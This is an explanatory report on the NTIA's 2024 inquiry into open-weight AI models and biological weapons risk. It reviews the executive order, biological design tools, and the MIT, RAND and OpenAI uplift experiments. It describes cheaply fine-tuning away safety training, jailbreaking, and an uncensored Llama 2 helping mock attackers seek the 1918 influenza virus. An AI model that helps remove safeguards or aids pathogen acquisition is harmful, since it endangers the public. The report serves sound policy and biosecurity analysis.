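# Biological risk evidence in the NTIA's 2024 inquiry into open-weight AI models

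## What was NTIA asked to decide, and how did biological weapons enter the inquiry?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In the first half of 2024 it studied whether the federal government should restrict powerful AI models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. President Joe Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. His order named three dangers of highly capable models, and the first was that people without expert training might find it much easier to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

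The study ended in July 2024 with NTIA's report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA advised against restricting the release of weights for now because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government instead monitor the risks, compare its findings with thresholds of concern, and stay ready to act, including by restricting future models if necessary.

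### Weights and open release

An AI model uses a long calculation to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as intended. Training is the expensive part. As NTIA (2024) pointed out when it announced the inquiry, a person who has the finished weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

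Many developers therefore keep their weights private. The public uses a closed model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request goes through the developer, so the developer can filter it, refuse it or close the user's account. Other developers, including Meta, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, have put the weights of some of their models online, though not always those of their best ones.

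Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer or on rented machines, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending records to an outside company, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with it. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. People do this to teach a model a neglected language or a specialist subject, but they can also use it to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B cost less than $200 and left the model's performance intact. Users can then share the altered model with others.

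Safeguards on closed models can also fail. People bypass them with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaking"), and researchers have undone them using the fine-tuning services that some developers sell through an API. But the developer of a closed model can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, or mix safety examples into it. NTIA judged that such countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

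A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but not the copies that users have already made and can share by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so no single party controls the distribution. This makes regulation difficult because a restriction is most effective before a release, when nobody has yet seen what the public will do with the model.

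A developer can also choose an arrangement between a closed service and a public download, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or widening access in stages and watching for problems at each one. Commenters repeatedly pressed this point on NTIA, but the White House had asked about weights that are "widely available", so those were the subject of the inquiry.

### The executive order

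Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. Section 4.6, on open weights, states that publishing the weights of a powerful model can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards ...". It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits to research (including AI safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international means of managing those risks and benefits.

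Section 4.6 gave NTIA no power to block a release, license a developer or set a binding rule. It could recommend any of these, but others would have to find the legal authority and act.

The section applies to a "dual-use foundation model", and the definition of that term is where weapons come in. To qualify, a model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and must be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Three examples of such tasks follow:

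- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The first example concerns non-experts, so a model that merely saved a trained virologist some time would not obviously fit it, although the general phrase about serious risk might still cover such a model. The barrier must also fall *substantially*, which has to be judged against what the barrier would have been without the model. The four verbs cover the steps from designing a weapon to using it, while a chatbot contributes most directly to the knowledge involved.

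Two other phrases of the definition bear on open weights in particular. A model counts if someone could easily modify it to do the dangerous task, and it counts even if the developer supplies it with safeguards meant to prevent that. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens could therefore still meet the definition.

Other sections of the order gave biology a larger place. Section 4.2 required companies building dual-use foundation models to report to the government on their safety testing. Until official testing guidance existed, those reports had to include any results on how far a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. Section 4.4 addressed AI and CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate the danger and recommend ways of overseeing the training, publication or use of risky models.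 He told the Secretary of Defense to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and he told the White House science office to draw up a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

So NTIA had a narrower question than the government's main investigators of AI and biological weapons, and in some ways a harder one. It had to assess how much making the weights public increases the risk, supposing that AI models do help with such weapons.

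### The launch event and the problem of small models

NTIA opened its consultation on 13 December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, began with a nuclear comparison rather than a biological one. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) recalled hearing a venture capitalist argue that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project". He thought the comparison was perhaps extreme, and he also raised the opposing worry that a handful of companies might end up controlling the most important models.

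Biology came up early in the panel that followed, according to the rough transcript in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2023). Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put biological and chemical weapons first among the misuses that concerned her. She conceded that current models added little to what a person could find with Google. She worried about later models, and about someone eventually combining the separate AI tools that already help with different stages of biological work into one easy-to-use system. Even then, she expected people who already had expertise and resources to benefit first.

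Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed a warning that MIT researchers had made a few months earlier, that Llama 2 could help people create biological weapons. He replied that the same information was on Wikipedia and in a 2019 National Academies report. He added that information alone does not produce an attack, because someone still has to make the agent in a laboratory. He wanted safeguards at that stage, at the companies that synthesise DNA.

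Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology observed that the feared biological capabilities did not seem to come from the largest models. Seger agreed, saying, "It's coming from the small models." She too thought that controlling access to DNA synthesis was probably the best place to focus for biological risks. She still favoured a computing-power threshold for other dangers, such as loss of control over very capable systems. Bankston wondered which specific risks a size limit would prevent if it probably would not stop chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

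### Biological design tools

These small models are mostly biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. They predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. Evo, which the Arc Institute announced in February 2024, works with DNA, RNA and proteins.

A language model learns mostly from text that people have written. It can gather information about a pathogen from many papers, explain it in plain words and answer follow-up questions, which might help a beginner a great deal. But that information is already available, and the beginner might have found it with a search engine. A biological design tool, by contrast, may produce a sequence or structure that appears in no paper or database. NTIA's report made the same distinction between tools that can create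 new information and language models that disseminate what is already widely available.

The comparison with a search engine is much weaker for a design tool. But such tools take specialised expertise to use, so they are poorly suited to the non-expert described in the executive order, and somebody has to test their predictions in a laboratory. The distinction between the two kinds of model may become less clear if a language model learns to operate the design tool for a beginner, which is roughly the combination Seger had in mind.

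The order's definition fits these tools poorly. Its weapons clause lists "design" first, yet some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far short of the required tens of billions. A model trained only on genetic sequences arguably also fails the requirement of broad data. The drafters recognized this difficulty in section 4.2 but made no similar adjustment in section 4.6. For the reporting duties in section 4.2, they set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, but made it a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

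NTIA partly ignored the gap. It used ten billion parameters as its working boundary, a looser reading than "tens of billions", and observed that design tools above that size were only beginning to appear. It thought Evo seemed to meet most of the requirements. It then argued that sufficiently capable design tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion because they could be used in biological and chemical weapons. Size was becoming a poor guide to the capability of language models too. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beat the seventy-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

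### The request for comment

NTIA formally invited public comment in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024. The notice does not mention biological weapons. NTIA quoted the definition of a dual-use foundation model but stopped just before its list of dangers, and NTIA's own examples of misuse were fake intimate images and disinformation campaigns. Commenters who wanted to discuss pathogens had to fit the subject under nine broad questions, most of which had several parts.

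Several of NTIA's questions were relevant to biological weapons. Question 2(d) came closest to addressing them. In it, NTIA asked whether states or other actors could use open weights in novel ways to create or worsen security risks, including risks to public health. In two follow-ups, it asked how those risks compare with the risks of closed models and with those of "other types of software systems and information resources". Evidence that an open-weight model gives dangerous answers is not enough to answer either follow-up without evidence of what the same person could have learned from a closed model or the internet.

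In question 5(a), NTIA asked which evaluations of a model could help determine the risks or benefits of releasing its weights, and in 5(d) whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, at what cost and how reliably. In 8(c), it asked which risk measures would outlast the current technology and whether to look at models outside the order's definition, which brought the small biological tools into the inquiry. Question 1(b), about how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, also became important to biosecurity, because the answer affects how much warning a government would get if a dangerous capability appeared first in a closed model.

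Commenters had thirty days, until 27 March. On 21 March, Davidson (2024) gave a talk, *National Security and Open Weight Models*, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said the agency had already learned to focus on the marginal risk of open weights, meaning what they add to the dangers of closed models and widely available information. This talk and the December launch are presumably the "two public events" that NTIA mentions in its report without naming them. The Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, also moderated a roundtable while comments were open. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND among the guests. RAND, a research institute, had published one of the few experiments on AI and biological attack planning in January.

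On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, which it made public. It later wrote that it had based its findings largely on these comments and on its meetings with outside experts.

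## What had been measured about AI and biological attacks by mid-2024?

NTIA had asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other sources of information. Very few experiments could help answer that question for biological weapons. Two, published in January 2024, compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. A third, from October 2023, tested an open-weight model but had no internet-only group.

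All three experiments used models from 2023, and later models have overtaken their results. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, for example, cites assessments that put language models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. They matter here because they were the evidence available in 2024.

### An altered Llama 2

The MIT warning about Llama 2 that Sayash Kapoor disputed at the launch event came from *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a would-be bioterrorist and had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity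 to it, so a release would probably not start a pandemic.

Participants queried two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model. The first was Meta's own chat version. Other developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the second so that it no longer refused requests, and Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers that the models mentioned.

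The researchers told participants to be completely open about their intent to kill. A real attacker would lie, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, which would refuse any plainly malicious request. Llama 2 already refused most such requests, so the experiment could show what happens to refusals after someone alters the weights.

The researchers scored the chat logs against a private list of the key information needed for several ways of getting the virus. Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered version almost always tried to help. No participant obtained everything needed for any route, although one came very close. When the researchers asked the altered model for the items participants had missed, it could supply them. The researchers could get through a complete route in under an hour, but they already knew what to ask and which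 answers to ignore. Participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and citations.

This is decent evidence that a model that refuses can be made to answer for a small amount of money. It is much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because no group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that a language model makes it quicker and easier to understand. That is reasonable, but "quicker and easier" is a comparison with searching, and they did not test that comparison. Their main conclusion was a forecast that future models would be capable enough to be dangerous and that releasing the weights would defeat any safeguards.

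### RAND's planning teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND experiment with 12 main teams of three researchers. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to help its political allies, and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet. The other two also had one of two language models, which RAND called A and B and did not name.

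Eight experts judged the plans. Four of them scored biological feasibility and four scored operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored the plans again. RAND combined the two averages into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

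This penalises a plan that is strong in one area and weak in the other, because good biology is of little use to an attacker who can't carry out the rest of the plan. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, but scores of 5 and 1 give only about 2.2.

| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
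| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the models had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. The judges considered none of the plans good enough to use.

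Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. But judging by the chat logs, the models' safeguards may also partly explain why they didn't help. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Model B talked more freely, but its users still spent time getting past its safeguards and checking its answers. RAND did not test models that someone had fine-tuned or stripped of safeguards, so its experiment can't show whether such models would have helped. This gap matters a great deal for open weights, because refusals seem to account for some of the failure to help, and a person with the weights can remove them.

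RAND ran three extra teams, all with a language model. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and they got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, made up of language-model specialists without biological or operational experience, got the highest score, 5.24. The researchers attributed this result to the team's careful reading of academic papers, so it is not clear evidence of uplift. The score may also be too high, because only four judges assessed that plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

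The executive order is about non-experts, so the two weak teams may be the most relevant ones in the experiment. But no similar team worked without a model, so these two might have done just as badly, or even worse, without one.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

On 31 January 2024, a few days after the RAND study, OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, so each condition had about 25 people from each group.

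Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks around different agents and processes, so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete recipe. An expert in virology and dual-use science graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the grades. The researchers used five measures:

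- accuracy, or whether the answer included the key steps
- completeness, or whether it included the details needed to carry them out
- innovation
- the time taken
- how difficult the participant found the task

On scales of 1 to 10, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. The researchers saw no clear effect on the other three measures. None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

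The completeness scores may partly reflect GPT-4's tendency to write long answers, while people who search the web often find a detail without writing it down. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that participants who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for correct later ones. That is defensible, since a real attempt would fail at the same point, but it can hide much of what a person learned.

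OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. It is therefore hard to say whether the experts gained more because they knew how to ask better questions or because their version answered more readily.

The expert half of the study is more relevant to the debate about open weights because only experts were given a version of GPT-4 without refusals. That version is a reasonable stand-in for an open-weight model of equal ability after someone has removed its safeguards. But the experts had doctorates, and the students were closer to the executive order's non-experts. Even the students were not very typical beginners. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI acknowledged that they were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

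### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test checks whether a difference is too large to be easily explained by chance, and the outcome depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. These results therefore do not establish that language models are no help.

OpenAI's numbers show how this works. Suppose the accuracy scores within each group of 25 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, meaning that they typically lay about that far from the group's average. The 1.5 is an assumption made for illustration. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically shifts the difference between two group averages, would then be:

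1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.42 points

The experts' gain of 0.88 points is about 2.1 times the standard error. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gain that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so taken alone the result would count as statistically significant.

But OpenAI made fifty comparisons, covering five measures on five tasks in two groups. With a 5 percent limit, two or three of the fifty would look significant even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of comparisons. For fifty comparisons, the limit becomes 0.1 percent, so a result with a 2 percent probability no longer passes.

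The correction reduces the risk of false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. On the same assumptions, if GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, an experiment of this size would have just over a 10% chance of detecting the effect. With 100 people in each condition instead of 25, the chance would be over 80%.

The students' result is even less informative. Assuming the same spread, the 95 percent confidence interval for their 0.25-point gain would run from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1. That interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, so GPT-4 could have made the students slightly worse or helped them more than it appeared to help the experts.

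OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. According to Walsh, this correction was the main point of dispute when the study came out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the study should leave readers more worried than comforted. The correction was right if total accuracy was one of many results the researchers happened to look at, but there was little need for it if total accuracy was their main question from the beginning.

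OpenAI itself warned against relying on statistical significance here. Standard methods mostly guard against reporting an effect that does not exist, but missing a real effect may be much worse in a test meant to give early warning of a catastrophe.

The RAND experiment was smaller still. Its reported figures imply a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 points worse with a language model to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have been a real effect, though it would have raised the average plan's score only from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still a bad plan. Mouton and colleagues said that their sample could detect only a difference of about one point or more, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh thought RAND had nevertheless overstated its findings by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had examined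 only the writing of plans.

The two experiments make a very large effect from the tested models unlikely, at least on these tasks, and their null results are not evidence of danger. Even a statistically significant result would not have shown whether the models meaningfully increase the chance of an attack, because nobody knew how many points on a ten-point scale correspond to such an increase. OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 for accuracy, though the choice of 8 was itself a judgement. The number was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant.

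### Planning an attack and carrying one out

Participants in all three experiments produced only text, so the studies provide very little evidence about whether a language model helps with laboratory work.

There is good reason to think that laboratory work is the harder part. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material they could find online without AI. Since bioterrorism is still rare, they inferred that people are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over fifty years, or about 0.02 percent (they misprinted it as 0.0001 percent). At least half of the 36 killed nobody.

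So improving a written plan might hardly change the chance that an attack succeeds. If most would-be attackers lack practical skill, a model would help them most by explaining why a laboratory experiment failed and what to try next. Neither RAND nor OpenAI tested this, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. A model could give this kind of help even if it didn't improve written plans, and it could also write an impressive protocol that a beginner couldn't carry out.

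The laboratory barrier may also change. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that machines can do a growing share of laboratory work, and that researchers can rent some of them remotely. Where machines can do the work, a person needs less manual skill, and good instructions become more valuable.

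### Design tools and specialised models

None of the experiments tested the biological design tools that had worried people at the launch event. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much tools such as Evo or RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, would help someone design a biological weapon. The small studies also hadn't tested a language model and a design tool together, the combination that Elizabeth Seger feared.

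OpenAI deliberately left this subject out of its tests. Its researchers distinguished between easier access to information about known threats and the creation of new ones, and tested only the first. They expected models to become helpful with known threats before they could help invent new ones. That order may be sensible for a company that makes language models, but design tools mainly raise the second concern, so OpenAI's tests provide little evidence about those tools.

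Researchers had also done little to test language models trained on virology papers. Gopal and colleagues had trained their altered Llama 2 on such papers and noticed no appreciable improvement in its accuracy or abilities. This is slight evidence against the worry that anyone can cheaply turn a general model into a specialist. But they did not compare the model with an internet-only group, or run a controlled comparison with the same model without the extra training. One $20 round of training is also weak evidence of what a determined group could achieve with more money and better data.

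No experiment had compared non-experts who were given an open-weight model without safeguards with non-experts who were not, which was the evidence NTIA most needed. NTIA later cited the RAND study repeatedly in its discussion of CBRN weapons, although RAND had not tested a model without safeguards.

### The Homeland Security report

Biden had ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess AI and CBRN threats, but its report came out almost three months after NTIA's consultation closed, too late for commenters to use. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on 21 June. The department consulted experts in AI and weapons, the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. Press accounts describe the report's conclusions as an assessment of risks and do not mention any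 new experiment.

The Department of Homeland Security was more worried than a quick reading of the January studies would suggest. It warned that wide access to advanced AI could give malicious actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). It also concluded that public AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver a biological weapon. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department recognised that attackers would still need access to a laboratory, but thought they might get around this, perhaps anonymously, by using "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers.

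The department also considered the specialised models that the three experiments had left out. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported the department's finding that AI was making it easier to run experiments to design new molecules, which malicious people could exploit. But the department found that some existing chemical and biological models failed often, produced false results or relied on questionable data. It expected these models to become more accurate with further development and saw defensive uses for AI, such as tracing an attack to its source.

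These conclusions are compatible with the experiments, because the department was writing mostly about what AI could do as it improved, while RAND and OpenAI had measured what particular models did in 2023. Its recommendations followed from that outlook. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the department wanted the government to consider keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease, out of public databases on which AI could train. It also wanted standard tests for language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. On the question before NTIA, it asked for government support in developing "granular release practices" for source code and model weights. The press accounts include no outright call to keep weights private.

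## Which commenters asked the government to prepare for biological misuse, and on what grounds?

The commenters who worried most about biological weapons largely accepted the weak results of the early experiments but objected to treating them as reassurance. They wanted the government to prepare while the risk still looked small, because nobody can recall published weights, and a government that waits for a dangerous open-weight model to appear will have lost its best chance to stop it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research group that had worked on biosecurity for 25 years, made this case most fully.

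### Why Johns Hopkins looked past current models

The Center began by conceding to NTIA that, based on public information, the language models of early 2024 did not substantially help anyone plan a biological attack. It agreed that marginal risk was the right thing to consider, and added that a competent plan is quite different from the skill and resources to carry it out. So it could not point to an existing open-weight model that the government should have stopped, and had to argue from where the technology was going.

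It mainly argued that models' present biological abilities are "a poor proxy" for those of the near and medium term. Closed models were improving quickly at tasks such as designing chemical and biological experiments. Open-weight models trailed them but were advancing too, and Meta, which had generally released its weights, planned to invest billions in models that would eventually lead the industry. Biological design tools were also growing, as was the amount of genetic data available to train them. Language models had begun to help people use these tools, so progress in one kind of model would make the other more useful.

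This forecast is less well supported than the concession, because nobody had measured how capable a model must be before it gives real help with a weapon. The Center did not claim to know, and asked the government to plan for a "reasonable probability" that open-weight models would one day give meaningful help. That is a modest standard for planning, though it would be a low one for a ban. Later events support at least part of the forecast, although biological expertise is not the same as practical help to an attacker. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological expertise.

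The Center also found OpenAI's January experiment less reassuring than OpenAI did. Experts with GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five tasks. The differences were not statistically significant, but the Center thought they suggested that later models might be more helpful than internet search. They are a reasonable hint of that, but the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able participants in the GPT-4 group could have raised its scores on every task.

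The Center also thought that laboratory work was becoming less of a barrier. It mentioned automated laboratories for rent and general language models that could already direct laboratory robots without having been trained to. The system it described most fully, in a footnote, designs proteins, has robots make and test them, and uses the results to improve the next round of designs. However, making a protein is much easier than growing a virus.

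Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made a similar argument that February to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency with duties under the executive order. They worried that a language model could tutor a beginner much as an experienced scientist would, but without detecting or objecting to malicious work. But they thought models could still give only fairly limited help with laboratory robots, and that hands-on skills such as growing cells remained an obstacle.

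### Evo and the limits of leaving data out

A developer who cannot rely on refusals might try to prevent a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant data out of training. The Center argued that once the weights are public, other people can undo this precaution by training the model further. Researchers had already turned Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose language model, into a medical model called BioMistral by training it on open-access papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They reported that it outperformed existing open-source medical models and could compete with proprietary ones.

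The Center's main example was Evo. In *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, Nguyen, Poli and colleagues describe training the model on 2.7 million genomes of prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) and of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. For safety, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as people, animals and plants. The Center knew of no technical barrier to someone else training Evo on those viruses at a fraction of the original cost, if they could get the data. It pointed out that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had already fine-tuned the model on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans.

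LatchBio's *Engineering AAVs with Evo and AlphaFold* describes how the company, which sells data software to biotechnology firms, fine-tuned Evo on a published dataset about adeno-associated viruses (AAVs). The dataset recorded how well variants of a short stretch of one shell protein produced working shells. LatchBio then generated new variants and screened them with AlphaFold. But it was demonstrating its software, and it called any biological results "mock". LatchBio's *How to Engineer Therapeutic AAVs* explains that these viruses do not cause disease in humans and that gene therapists use them to carry treatments into cells.

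The example shows that a developer's choice of training data does not restrict what others train the model on. LatchBio fine-tuned Evo in only a few weeks and needed nobody's permission. This does not show that fine-tuning gave Evo the abilities its developers had tried to withhold, because LatchBio published no real measurements of Evo before and after, and a short piece of a harmless virus's shell is far from a whole dangerous virus.

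Leaving data out can still limit what a model can do when it is released. Nguyen and colleagues found that Evo could not predict how mutations affect human proteins, most likely because it had learned from prokaryotes. They thought further training on mammalian genes could improve it, which fits the Center's argument. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues provided better evidence in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they found that leaving out viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving those proteins, but that a modest amount of further training restored the lost performance.

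Restoring a missing ability in this way requires the missing data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, several of them at Johns Hopkins or RAND, therefore propose controlling access to the most hazardous new pathogen data while leaving the vast majority of biological data unrestricted.

In its report, NTIA quoted the Center's remarks on Evo in a footnote to a sentence about the risk that design tools create new information. But the Center had been discussing how easily other people can undo a developer's precautions.

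### Two pandemic risks and an export control held in reserve

The Center did not ask NTIA to deal with every kind of biological harm. It wanted the government to concentrate, at a minimum, on models that could do either of two things:

- substantially accelerate or simplify the return of viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or exist only in laboratories and virus collections
- substantially enable, accelerate or simplify the creation of new or enhanced biological agents that could start a pandemic

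This list is narrower than the executive order's definition because it excludes anthrax and toxins, which can kill many people but do not spread through a population as a pandemic virus does. It is also broader, since the order's example concerns non-experts, while the Center also worried about trained scientists, and about governments that might use AI to run a weapons programme more cheaply or to develop a more transmissible pathogen. The list therefore covers design tools, which are most useful to experts. The Center wanted the government to develop tests for both risks.

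The Center also asked NTIA to consider a narrow export control. The Department of Commerce already restricts exports of goods, software and technical data that could help someone make biological weapons, and Congress reinforced that mandate in 2018. Export controls can also cover technical information shared inside the United States. The government had used them in a few controversial cases to stop people from publishing software or computer files. The Center therefore thought Commerce could "conceivably" stop a developer from posting the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to download.

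Using an existing power would not require a new law, but the Center acknowledged difficulties. It cited the legal battles over encryption software as a warning. It noted that the Australia Group, through which the United States and other countries coordinate controls on biological weapons technology, exempts software "in the public domain", which might well cover freely downloadable models. It also asked NTIA to consider whether people could get equally dangerous models from countries outside American control, since an American rule would achieve much less if they could.

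Two days before the Center filed its comment, a group of civil society organisations and academics, including the Federation of American Scientists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned Commerce against broad export controls on general-purpose models. The Center agreed that open models have large benefits, including for public health, and said it was not proposing to impose controls in 2024. It wanted officials to work out beforehand which abilities would justify a control and how to limit it to the few most worrying models, so that they could act if such a model appeared.

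The idea of singling out biological models appears in NTIA's report, where the chapter on options, *Policy Approaches*, gives models trained on biological data as an example of what restrictions might cover. But the United States did not apply export controls to any AI model until June 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. It restricted Anthropic's models because it was concerned that users might get past the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A similar order would come too late for weights that had already been published, which is a good reason to settle the rules in advance, as the Center had suggested.

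### OpenAI's case for testing before release

OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that its January experiment had found "no significant marginal risk" from GPT-4, but the experiment was too small to justify that much reassurance. The company was more careful about catastrophic risks from more advanced models, saying it could neither rule them out nor be certain that they were imminent.

OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess them for catastrophic risks before release and, if the risk is high, first put appropriate safeguards in place. The same duty would apply whether the developer planned to release the weights or only offer an API. OpenAI gave its own Preparedness Framework as an example. Under that policy, the company rates a model's risk in several areas, including CBRN weapons, as low, medium, high or critical. It does not deploy a model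 rated high or critical unless safeguards bring the risk down to medium.

OpenAI added that if the developer plans to publish the weights, the tests should account for what a malicious user could feasibly do to the model, including fine-tuning it. Esvelt and colleagues at SecureBio had suggested to NIST that developers test each model both with its safeguards and after fine-tuning had removed them. If only the altered version crossed a danger threshold, they wrote, standards might rule out open release.

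OpenAI acknowledged that the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to rely on safeguards. It suggested that if a future model posed severe risks, strengthening defences outside the model might be the way to reduce them. For biology, it named better screening of DNA orders and public health systems that are better at spotting new outbreaks. A developer could also warn others early about a dangerous ability, or limit access for a time, so that they could prepare. OpenAI thought society would need such defences in any case, because the abilities of the leading models would eventually spread widely.

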